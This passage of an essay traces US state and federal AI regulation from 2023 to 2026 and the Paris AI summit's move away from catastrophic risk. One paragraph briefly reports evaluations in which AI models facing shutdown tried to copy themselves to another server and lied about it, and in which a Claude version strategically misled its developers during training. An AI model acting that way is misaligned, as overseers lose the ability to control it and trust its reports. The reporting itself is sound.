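State legislatures can regulate private employers, landlords and lenders, which neither memo covered. Colorado went furthest, passing the first broad state law on discrimination by AI, SB 24-205, in May 2024. Companies using "high-risk" systems for decisions such as those about jobs, housing and loans would have had to assess the systems' effects, run risk-management programmes and tell people that AI was involved, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement*.

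Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination closely resembles the Blueprint's. Both cover different treatment and impact that disfavour people because of a protected trait, though Colorado's is limited to unlawful cases. The wording is distinctive enough that Nelson's office plausibly influenced it, but the sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, has not publicly credited the office. Lawmakers also had the European Union's AI Act as a model for the high-risk category.

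The law never took effect. AI companies and Governor Jared Polis objected that it went too far, and legislators postponed it from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the original "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

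Colorado legislators removed the risk programmes, impact assessments and bias audits, according to National Law Review's *Rocky Mountain Rewrite* (2026). They kept the protections for individuals. A company must tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what the tool contributed and what kinds of personal data it used. The person can correct false information and ask for a review by someone with authority to overrule the system. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

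Colorado and the federal government have kept different protections that rights-based critics wanted. A federal agency must examine a high-impact system before using it but need not tell people that the system influenced a decision about them. Colorado requires companies to tell people, but not to examine the system first. Its approach finds a faulty tool only after the tool has turned people down and some of them have complained. Enough people may complain about a mass-market lender, but job applicants rarely know how others fared, so they are unlikely to notice a pattern. Colorado's ordinary laws against discrimination still apply.

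Colorado's new AI law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the detailed rules for 26 October 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was on hold because Elon Musk's company xAI had sued in April over the earlier law.

Illinois has kept the focus on discrimination. An amendment to its Human Rights Act has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker. It prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected traits. Employers must also tell people that they are using AI in decisions such as hiring. The amendment covers only employment, so it is narrower than Colorado's original act, but companies already have to obey it. Connecticut has focused on job losses. Since 1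 October 2026, employers there have had to disclose whether AI was involved in large layoffs in the formal notices that precede them, Mills reported.

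## Why did innovation-first sceptics gain in Washington in 2025 while ethics critics lost?

While Colorado and Illinois were writing rules on automated decisions, Republicans in Washington were trying to stop states from enforcing any AI rules. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, had proposed something similar a year earlier, and the House passed a version of the idea in May 2025. That same year, critics of algorithmic discrimination lost most of the federal rules on unequal treatment, and some researchers working on related subjects lost their grants.

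Both groups thought officials paid too much attention to extinction, so their doubts about that risk can't explain why one gained and the other lost. The innovation-first sceptics may have gained because they wanted what the new administration already wanted, because they had allies in office, or because they benefited from the influence of large companies. The ethics critics may have lost because the administration was hostile to work on bias and equity, regardless of their views on extinction.

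### A view the administration already held

In November 2020, near the end of Trump's first term, his budget office told agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard". Thierer quoted the memo in May 2024 in the R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. The memo came out more than two years before the pause letter, so people who became known by responding to that letter cannot have inspired it.

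Ng and LeCun held an online event against the pause on 7 April 2023. They accepted that governments would act on particular uses of AI but thought it a serious mistake to stop developing the underlying technology. In *On Pausing AI*, Thierer (2023) recommended the discussion to his readers. He had already defended "permissionless innovation", the freedom to develop a technology without asking a regulator first, for years, so Ng and LeCun mainly gave people like him the backing of two famous scientists. The administration's general dislike of AI regulation agrees with all three men's views, but by the standard applied to everyone else, that agreement counts as a coincidence.

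Thierer made a more detailed case against planning for extinction than Ng did. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), he argued that a pause would fail because many countries would not stop while their adversaries carried on. He thought global control could also create new dangers, by making nations hostile to one another or by depriving people of inventions that reduce other risks. He wanted to reserve the word "existential" for threats to humanity's survival, and warned of "threat inflation", or raising more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. But he allowed that some uses, such as pervasive facial recognition by the police, might need precautionary rules, a point the ethics critics had been making for longer.

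The change of president explains only part of the shift. The AI Now Institute says it began at the end of Biden's term, when his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a speech that presented the government as helping the leading AI companies in a contest with China. Ethics critics were therefore losing ground before the election, though much more slowly than after it.

### People in office

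Sacks, who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, was the best known of four officials with similar views. Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, now ran the White House science office. Sriram Krishnan, a senior adviser on AI, came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Dean Ball, a policy writer, joined the science office in the spring of 2025 and was the main staff drafter of the administration's AI strategy, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*.

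Ball is the closest link between the sceptics and the White House. On 3 April 2025 he published an article with Thierer and the free-speech campaigner Greg Lukianoff arguing that state AI rules threatened innovation and free speech. No academic critic of extinction talk is known to have had a co-author drafting federal policy that year. But Ball didn't want to leave the most powerful models entirely alone. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, his 2025 paper quoted above on regulatory capture, proposes that private bodies under government supervision certify developers who volunteer, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits.

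Nelson and Venkatasubramanian had left the government before the election, and nobody with their views replaced them. Experts gain influence by taking office, as Haas argued, but presidents usually appoint people who already agree with them. This makes it hard to separate the appointees' influence from the administration's existing aims.

### What went into the Action Plan

Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser, signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. They quoted Vance's Paris remark about regulation and incumbents in the introduction, and later called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Their section on regulation cited executive orders and a 1934 statute, but no outside expert. A technology and defence forum held the launch with *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosted.

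Thierer had sent recommendations in March, and several passages match what he or other sceptics had asked for. The table lists these alongside passages that innovation-first sceptics had not campaigned for.

| What the White House proposed | Who had asked for something like it | Likelier or rival cause |
|---|---|---|
| Find and repeal federal rules that hinder AI | Thierer, since 2024 | Trump's general deregulation order of January 2025 |
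| Consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funds | Thierer opposed the laws but had not proposed using money | A Senate plan that tied state AI laws to broadband money |
| Speed up slow adoption, partly through supervised trials | Narayanan and Kapoor, who also see adoption as the bottleneck | Competition with China, and firms selling AI |
| Remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal risk framework | Thierer had attacked rules based on "algorithmic fairness" | Trump's wider campaign against diversity programmes |
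| Test frontier models for national security risks | AI safety researchers | Work begun under Biden |
| Make federally funded researchers buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders | Biosecurity specialists | A screening framework from Biden's term |

The passage on adoption shows that agreement on one point can mean little. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the White House said organisations were slow to use existing models. But it listed complex regulation among the causes and wanted a "try-first" culture, while Narayanan and Kapoor think some of the delay is sensible because mistakes in hospitals and courts do real harm.

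The White House's AI Action Plan departs most clearly from innovation-first thinking in its passages on testing. The White House warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It assigned the testing of frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (*2025 AI Action Plan*, AGORA archive copy, 2025). CAISI was Biden's AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and redefined its tasks in June 2025 (House Science Committee hearing papers, 2026). The White House also admitted that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given answer, and proposed a military research programme on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

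Safety advocates were fairly pleased with the White House's AI Action Plan. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in *White House Releases AI Action Plan* that the plan was about increasing oversight "while maintaining a hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations". Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI expected the plan's work on interpretability to help make frontier models more secure.

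Specialists in biological threats plausibly influenced the Plan, since they made a similar request before it came out. Laboratories can order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, who may or may not check whether an order contains part of a dangerous virus. In its comments to the administration, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked it to preserve the existing framework for screening orders. The White House went further and wanted the requirement enforced, instead of relying on researchers to vouch for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended the same screening in May 2026, too late to have affected the Plan.

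The administration therefore did more in 2025 about catastrophic misuse than about discrimination, even though many innovation-first sceptics considered the misuse risk overstated. Whether experts doubted extinction risk did not determine whether the administration acted on their concerns.

### Hostility to work on bias

Deleting references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework makes sense only if officials objected to the subject. Companies use the framework voluntarily, so the deletion frees nobody from a legal duty, and a dislike of regulation alone would not explain it.

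The cancelled research grants support the same conclusion, because research does not regulate anyone. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of American academic computer science, began ending grants that it said no longer fitted its priorities. Its examples included misinformation and diversity, equity and inclusion, two of the three subjects the White House wanted removed from the risk framework three months later. The foundation ended more than a thousand grants within weeks. Many were for science education and had nothing to do with AI, so researchers on algorithmic bias lost grants because of a much wider campaign, not because they had lost an argument about AI policy.

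Thierer had complained in 2024 that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and Biden's directives amounted to regulation without Congress. He was objecting to compulsory rules, which is not a reason to cancel research. Hostility therefore better explains what the ethics critics lost, while the administration's existing aims better explain what the innovation-first sceptics gained.

The AI Now Institute reported that Republicans were also targeting safety advocates who backed bills like SB 1047, and cited Senator Ted Cruz's investigation of one AI non-profit. But the administration kept the government's testing of frontier models.

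### The "learning period"

Thierer's most distinctive idea was a temporary ban on new AI regulation, which he published in May 2024 and put to Congress's Joint Economic Committee the following month (Thierer 2024). He wanted Congress to block any new general AI regulator, licensing schemes and open-ended liability, and to override state laws that hindered a national market.

He set out the reasoning at greater length for a House committee in April 2025, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025). State legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills in three months, compared with 743 in all of 2024. He argued that a large company can pay lawyers to follow 50 sets of rules, but a start-up often can't. He thought the best remedy would be a single national law, but Congress might not agree on one. In his view, a pause on new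 AI rules would let companies grow and give officials time to learn which problems needed them, while existing laws on fraud, discrimination and faulty products still applied. As precedents, he cited a 1998 law that restricted state taxes on internet access and a 2004 law that protected the new business of flying people into space.

Those precedents are much narrower than a general ban on AI laws. The figures also count bills, most of which never pass. *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, an article in Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposed most such laws, put the number of state AI laws in force at nearly 100.

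In *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Lichfield, 2025), the journalist Gideon Lichfield partly agreed with Thierer and accepted a narrow pause on rules for building AI. But he found that most state AI laws govern how people use it, such as New Hampshire's ban on AI-generated deepfakes in political campaigns. He compared these laws to speed limits, which do not govern how cars are built. He also used Thierer's argument against him, saying that legislators would learn more about which rules work from 50 states trying different ones than from a decade without any. The objection is strong, though states learn slowly from one another and companies bear the cost of failed experiments.

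The House passed a far broader version on 22 May 2025 as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. It voted 215 to 214 to bar states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). Thierer's original proposal had left room for state authority over education, insurance and law enforcement, but he supported the House version. The day before the vote, he told a subcommittee that states could still pass laws that treated AI like any other technology.

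Lichfield credited Thierer with first suggesting the learning period. The committee that received Thierer's April filing approved the ban less than six weeks later. This is a strong case of plausible influence, though the credit comes from a journalist, not a legislator. Thierer supplied the method more than the aim. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, had already said in March that America must not "regulate like Europe or California regulates", and Thierer quoted the remark back to him. This fits Kingdon's account, in which a specialist has a proposal ready and an election brings in people who want to use it.

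Fei-Fei Li's article against California's SB 1047 also had a small, unintended part in the campaign. Thierer told the subcommittee that Newsom had vetoed the bill after Democrats in Congress asked him to, and those Democrats had cited Li. Thierer used the episode to argue for restraining every state, which Li had not asked for.

### Ninety-nine votes to one

Republicans had put the ban in a budget bill because such a bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority. But Senate rules require each part of a budget bill to affect spending or revenue. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired, therefore tied its version to $500 million in new broadband funding. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, objected in its *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025) that states would have to choose between internet access and protecting the public.

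Cruz then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* describes a compromise that would have lasted five years. According to PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, it also included language on child safety and on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice. Blackburn withdrew her support within days, saying there were problems with the language. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

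The vote count overstates the opposition. Cruz voted to remove his own provision after the deal collapsed, which left his colleagues little reason to defend it. He said the compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support.

The defeat is still the best test of how much officials and companies could achieve. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that Sacks and Kratsios backed the ban and that it was the top priority for big technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". These allies could shape documents the White House wrote on its own, but they could not keep the support of a Republican senator whose state had a music industry.

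*Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget*, by Public Citizen, a consumer group that fought the moratorium, lists 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers among the opponents. More than 140 organisations, including universities and trade unions, signed an open letter against it. Safety advocates also opposed it, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which objected to overriding the states without adequate federal safeguards.

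Ethics critics count the vote as their clearest success of the year. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published an outline warning that the ban could affect civil rights laws, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. The privacy group EPIC thanked her and Blackburn in *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (EPIC, 2025). But Blackburn decided the outcome, saying that technology companies could go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She did not mention biased hiring software there. Ethics critics plausibly influenced the result along with others, but child safety groups and musicians have a better claim to have changed her vote.

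Cruz attributed more of the ban's defeat to the left. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that he blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and activists who wanted to "mandate woke AI", and notes that he left out the many Republican governors, legislators and attorneys general who had opposed him.

### The December order

The administration then tried to achieve part of the House ban's aim without Congress. In the Action Plan, published three weeks after the vote, the White House told agencies to limit AI-related funding to a state if its AI rules might make the money less effective. It added that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws", a concession missing from the House ban. Thierer returned to Congress later in the year to argue again for a national framework.

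On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some broadband money. In the order's opening, Trump singled out only one state law, Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to produce false results. He also asked for a proposal to Congress for a national law that would not override state protections for children, the issue on which Blackburn had fought.

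The order's choice of Colorado as its example fits the hostility explanation. Someone worried mainly about regulation of AI models would have had at least as much reason to cite California's SB 53. The order's methods also owe little to Thierer, who had asked Congress to act and had not suggested lawsuits or withholding money.

Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), published the same month, answered the complaint about 50 sets of rules by pointing out that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with them. It also noted that Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, wanted to regulate AI in his state.

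An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in 2026 the states mostly continued to regulate AI. The Illinois and Connecticut rules took effect. New York completed its RAISE Act, which requires safety protocols from frontier developers and which critics of state regulation had named as a typical threat. Mondaq reported in April that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, but the order was hardly the main cause. Governor Polis had asked for a national law to override the original when he signed it in 2024, and he had endorsed the federal moratorium a year before the repeal.

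### Public computing for researchers

One programme with an academic champion, the National AI Research Resource, survived the change of government. In 2020 Li and John Etchemendy, then co-directors of Stanford's AI institute, called for a national research cloud, a large computing system for university scientists who could not afford what companies had. Congress set up a task force, including Li, to plan it. In January 2023 the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. A year later the National Science Foundation opened a smaller pilot, with companies donating some of the computing.

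In the Action Plan, the White House promised to build a "lean and sustainable" operation from the pilot and bring in more private computing, but it did not say how much it would spend. Li's influence on the original design is better supported than most claims of this kind because she helped write it. It is plausible that she also influenced Trump's decision to keep the pilot, but the evidence for that is weaker.

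The programme probably lasted because its supporters could justify it to either party. The AI Now Institute complained that officials had first presented it as a counterweight to the large companies' power, and that Biden had recast it in 2024 as a way to keep America competitive. The change made it easier for the next administration to adopt the programme. It also means that a resource meant to reduce universities' dependence on technology companies now depends partly on those companies' donations.

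### The ethics groups' reply

In its 2025 report, the AI Now Institute attributed the losses to a change in what people took for granted about AI. It argued that a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" had made regulation seem the opposite of innovation, and that subsidies, energy projects and faster permits had become the acceptable forms of government involvement. It traced much of this to the fight over SB 1047, when Democrats also began to describe regulation as a threat to the economy. This explanation fits the companies, the Democrats and Sullivan's speech well. It is less convincing about the grants, which were cancelled in a fight over diversity programmes that had little to do with AI's image.

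AI Now also described an alliance of technology lobbyists and fossil-fuel companies that had supported a 2024 Senate bill to speed up energy projects, arguing that AI needed the power. In July 2025 it joined unions and consumer, civil rights and environmental groups in a statement called the People's AI Action Plan, which they released just before the White House published its own plan. The signatories accused technology and oil lobbyists of writing AI policy and asked for a policy that served public wellbeing and shared prosperity. It came too late to affect the White House plan, and the administration was unlikely to be persuaded anyway. But the statement committed the ethics critics to working with unions and with people who objected to data centres, much as the vote three weeks earlier had put them on the same side as child safety groups and Republican attorneys general.

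## Who moved the AI summits away from catastrophic risk?

On 11 February 2025, Vice President Vance presented the administration's view at a summit in Paris, saying he had not come to discuss AI safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said. The summit was the third in a series that had begun in Britain in November 2023 with catastrophic risk as its main subject, but by 2025 that was one subject among many. France had chosen this direction before the election that made Vance vice president, so he did not cause the change.

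### Bletchley and its critics

The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted governments to concentrate on frontier models, which might help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction or escape human control. Twenty-eight countries, including France, warned of "catastrophic" harm in a joint declaration. A handful of companies promised to let governments test new models before release, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute.

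Some headlines called the Bletchley summit "a waste of time" and a "doom-obsessed mess". Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute and attended the summit, later said the focus on existential risk "was really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, one of the four academics who had answered the pause letter, thought this focus had "drowned out a lot of the other types of concerns". She also complained that much of the talk of existential harm gave policymakers nothing they could do now.

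Mitchell's first complaint is stronger when applied to a summit than to the public, because ministers have only two days and a session on one danger leaves less time for others. Her second is weaker, because testing models before release is a specific step governments can take, and officials began doing it within about a year.

### Harris in London

Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, made a similar case on the summit's first day in a separate speech at the US embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she described an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and about a young father whom the police wrongly imprison because of biased facial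 recognition. She wanted governments to define AI safety as covering "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals.

Harris called the larger dangers profound and said they demanded global action. But her examples were cyberattacks and biological weapons, both forms of misuse, and she did not mention loss of control. In the same speech, she announced the American safety institute and $200 million from ten philanthropic foundations for work on subjects such as workers' rights and discrimination.

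The speech is good evidence that rights-based critics had influenced the American government. Harris presented the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as the foundation for the executive order Biden had signed two days earlier. Two Democrats in Congress praised her for adopting an inclusive definition of safety, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London* (2023). It is harder to say whether she influenced the summits. Diplomats negotiate a declaration before the leaders arrive, so the speech came too late to affect the Bletchley declaration, and nobody has shown that the French planned their own summit with it in mind.

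The series had already begun to change by its second meeting, in Seoul in May 2024. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) pointed out that the organisers dropped "safety" from the title and added innovation and inclusion as main themes. The most concrete result still concerned safety, with 16 companies from the United States, China, France, Canada and South Korea promising to identify, assess and manage the risks of their systems. Vance told the Paris audience that safety had been the title of the conference "a year ago", but the Seoul organisers had already removed the word.

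### The French commission

France signed the Bletchley declaration, but its government had already turned to a different group of advisers. In September 2023 it appointed a commission of 15 experts led by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, an engineer with a doctorate in AI who had run a telecommunications association and a facial recognition company. In *AI impact, futures stakes, and governance*, Varoquaux (2024), a researcher who sat on the commission, counted eight technology executives, four academics and three people from civil society among its members.

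The members included Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, the leading French developer of AI models. *Introduction to French AI Policy*, a post on a forum for people concerned with AI safety, describes both as notable sceptics of catastrophic risk. A third member, the former digital minister Cédric O, had invested in Mistral and worked to loosen the European Union's rules for general-purpose models.

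The commission published its advice in March 2024. Under the question "Should we be afraid of AI?", the French AI Commission (2024), in *AI: Our Ambition for France*, answered "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant". Its members sorted the risks into three groups:

- **Imperfection**: false answers, biased results, leaks of private information.
- **Malicious use**: computer crime, disinformation and possibly biological weapons, though the members cited one study to argue that generative AI made such weapons no easier to produce than an online search did.
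- **Systemic risks**: lost jobs, weaker cultural and linguistic diversity, and the concentration of power in a few countries and companies.

The members put existential threats in the third group, writing that these prospects were "still hypothetical" and "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". They compared the fear of AI to an old belief that the speed of trains would blind passengers.

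The comparison with older inventions resembles the normal-technology view, and the commission also used electricity as its model for how slowly productivity gains arrive. But Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay 13 months later, so it cannot have been the source. The commission was also more optimistic than they were. It estimated a delay of about twenty years for electricity and expected a shorter one for generative AI, because firms can adopt it more easily.

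The commission wrote that 60 experts and celebrities had signed a declaration on extinction in the spring of 2023, but its footnote cited the pause letter, a different text from a different organisation. *Counter Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, a hostile reply, is right about this embarrassing mistake. It treats the confusion as a sign of carelessness and also accuses the commission of mocking existential risk with no scientific justification. The second charge goes too far, because the commission did give a reason, that no AI could yet surpass people at every task. It also wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new risks. But its reason concerned the systems of 2024, while the people who signed the extinction statement were mostly worried about later ones.

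The commission was not innovation-first in Adam Thierer's sense either. Its members called for about €5 billion of public investment a year, a World AI Organisation that would set binding standards, and an international fund of €500 million a year for AI in the public interest.

LeCun helped produce the report, but it is not known how much of its passage on extinction was his. The commission's members met weekly for months and approved the text as a majority consensus, and several of them had their own reasons to agree with him. Without LeCun, the commission would still have included Mensch, O and several other technology executives.

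### "A science fiction moment"

While Bouverot was finishing the report, an aide to President Emmanuel Macron phoned to ask her to organise the next summit. Because she wrote the advice and also built the agenda, the link between them is stronger than most in this history. In her introduction to the summit's press kit, Bouverot mentioned the commission as part of France's recent thinking on AI.

Bouverot gave the summit the themes of AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust, and the sessions ran in parallel. The possibility that an AI system might escape human control was not on the agenda. "There's no evidence of that risk today," she said in an interview shortly before the summit. She thought the Bletchley summit had taken place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, when "there was a bit of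 a science fiction moment".

Bouverot's claim about the evidence was too strong. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models, had put several leading ones in a fictional situation where they faced shutdown. Some tried to copy themselves to another server and lied about it when the researchers asked. In the same month Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, reported that a version of Claude had strategically misled its developers during training. The copying attempts failed, and Apollo had designed the scenario to see what the models would do, so Bouverot could fairly have said that no system was able to escape. Yoshua Bengio thought the possibility could no longer be dismissed as science fiction. He had just published an international scientific report on AI safety that 30 countries backed.

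Bouverot also denied that her summit was changing the debate, saying "We didn't make that change in the global discourse," and added that she was happy people were now talking about AI's tangible effects. A host has reasons to present her own preference as the general view, but the Seoul agenda and Harris's speech partly support her. Still, France made some decisions itself. Organisers in Seoul had widened the subject and still obtained new promises from companies. For Paris, Bouverot chose to tidy up the existing promises and make them compatible, saying that companies had already made "quite a lot of commitments".

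Several people who wanted safety on the agenda took this as a retreat. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had attended Schumer's eighth forum, thought France was signalling that it would put no obligations on companies doing business there. Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk, said it looked like "a French industry fair". Bengio welcomed the organisers' wish to spread AI's benefits to poorer countries, but argued that a danger as grave as loss of control justified precautions even without scientific agreement.

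### Li, Nelson and Vance

The speakers in Paris were more varied than the agenda. Michael Jordan, a Berkeley computer scientist who also works at a French research institute, opened the official science days on 6 February. According to HEC Paris, he called the race to build the biggest language model a "Silicon Valley Fever Dream" that was "going to ruin us". He meant that the race was a waste, not that it could lead to extinction.

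Fei-Fei Li gave the summit's opening speech on 10 February. Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on...* summarises three principles for policymakers that she had published before the speech.

1. Policy should follow science, not science fiction. Officials should deal with AI as it is and ignore grand scenarios, "whether utopia or apocalypse".
2. Policy should be pragmatic and not ideological, so that it limits unintended consequences and still rewards innovation.
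3. Policy should help everyone who builds AI, including universities and open-source developers, who suffer most when access to models is restricted.

To support the first principle, Li wrote that chatbots "are not forms of intelligence with intentions, free will or consciousness". The statement is reasonable but does not answer people like Russell and Bengio, who worry about what a system does in pursuit of a goal. The models in Apollo's tests did not need to be conscious to copy files. Rob Reich, a Stanford colleague of Li's who was also in Paris, agreed that AI consciousness was science fiction but told Stanford HAI that dismissing safety to go faster "betrays a dangerous myopia".

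Li developed the second principle in her speech, asking governments to regulate what people do with AI instead of "hindering the upstream exploration" of a young technology. Andrew Ng had used the same distinction against California's SB 1047. But Li spent as much time on the power of large companies. She warned that curiosity-driven research and open-source work will suffer if only a handful of firms control the resources, according to Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li warns policymakers...*. Both Vance and critics of big technology companies could use parts of the speech to support their positions.

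That evening Macron gave a dinner at the Elysée Palace for heads of state and chief executives. Nelson, who sat on the summit's steering committee, was one of the speakers, and Vance was in the audience. In her speech, *Three Fallacies* (Nelson, 2025), she said it is a mistake to think that efficiency and scale are the purpose of AI, that safety must be traded against progress, or that public benefits will arrive by themselves. She cited the catalytic converter, which environmental standards had helped bring about. Harris had also called the supposed conflict between protection and innovation a "false choice" in London.

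Vance rejected that argument the next day. He said that countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety". He warned other governments, especially the European Union, against "tightening the screws" on AI, and repeated his suspicion that incumbents want regulation for their own benefit.

### The statement

Sixty nations, including France, India and China, signed the final statement. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, though both had signed the earlier texts. The US government published no formal explanation, but Vance had made its dislike of international rules clear in his speech. A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

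Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris summit statement, but some commentators overlooked how different their objections were. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks fears of extinction are far-fetched. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he praised the statement for giving priority to "making innovation in AI thrive" and regretted that the two countries had missed a chance to push speculative risks aside for good. But Britain had complained that the text did too little about security. Innovation was also only one of the statement's several priorities, along with access for poorer countries, the labour market and the environment.

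Safety advocates, unlike MacCarthy, disliked the statement. Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the pause letter, said the process begun at Bletchley had been "guillotined". In The Guardian's *‘Engine of inequality’*, he compared the meeting to a film in which politicians and journalists refuse to believe a comet is approaching, and said "asteroid denial is back in full swing".

### Why France did it

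The possible causes became active at different times, which rules some of them out.

| Possible cause | When it was in place | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| France's wish to depend less on American technology | By 2018 | The agenda and the investment deals |
| Mistral's interest in open models and light rules | 2023 | The agenda, through the commission and the government |
| Complaints about Bletchley | November 2023 | The wider list of subjects |
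| The commission's scepticism about extinction | March 2024 | The absence of loss of control |
| Trump's return to office | January 2025 | The American speech and the refusal to sign |
| DeepSeek's cheap and capable Chinese model | January 2025 | The mood at the meeting |
| Li's speech | February 2025 | The tone, if anything |

The change of US government came too late to explain the agenda. Biden was still president when Washington AI Network (2024) interviewed Bouverot on 19 July 2024, and France was already calling the meeting the AI Action Summit. Five days later, Pouget wrote that France had lowered the priority of frontier risks. An American delegation under Kamala Harris might have signed the final text and would surely have given a different speech, but it would have attended the same sessions.

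French industrial policy best explains the agenda. Pouget traced it to Macron's long campaign for a European "third way" between America and China. Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018, and France had for at least a decade treated open-source software as a means to sovereignty. Mistral, recently valued at $2 billion, gave France a company to defend. France had signed the declarations on grave risks while playing those risks down at home, and it nearly blocked the EU's AI Act to protect developers of powerful models.

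Suspicion of American motives also played a part. Biden's 2023 order required American cloud companies to report when foreigners used their computers to train powerful models. According to Pouget, the French commission described this as an attempt to slow other countries down, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination. This is a version of the regulatory capture argument in which a country, rather than a company, benefits from the rules, and it would have appealed to French officials whatever they thought about the risk of extinction from AI.

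In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Macron called the future of AI "a political issue, one of sovereignty". At the summit he announced €109 billion of investment in French AI and 35 sites ready for data centres, according to UnHerd (2025). In 2024, the commission had similarly asked the government to make France a major location for computing power and simplify procedures. GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* concluded that the country was more interested in attracting investors than in leading Europe on regulation.

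Public opinion does not explain the change. The commission cited a 2023 Ipsos survey in which 68% of French people wanted a pause in AI development, and the share was even higher in China and the United States. It presented the result as an example of how fear accompanies fascination, and recommended speeding up development.

Reich attributed the new mood to French ambition, the open-source movement, and DeepSeek, whose success had turned attention to competition between states. LeCun belongs to the open-source movement and helped advise on France's ambitions, so his influence on the agenda is plausible. The case for Li's influence is weaker. The organisers clearly agreed with her, since they invited her to open the meeting, but they had fixed the programme before she spoke. She and Bouverot both used the phrase "science fiction" within days of each other, but it was too common by then to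 show that either had borrowed it.

### What the ethics critics got

There was less talk of extinction at the Paris summit, as ethics critics had asked, but they did not get much else they wanted. None of the summit's themes dealt with discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers who label data, though the theme on the future of work came close to the last. The summit's best-known moments were an investment announcement and Vance's speech.

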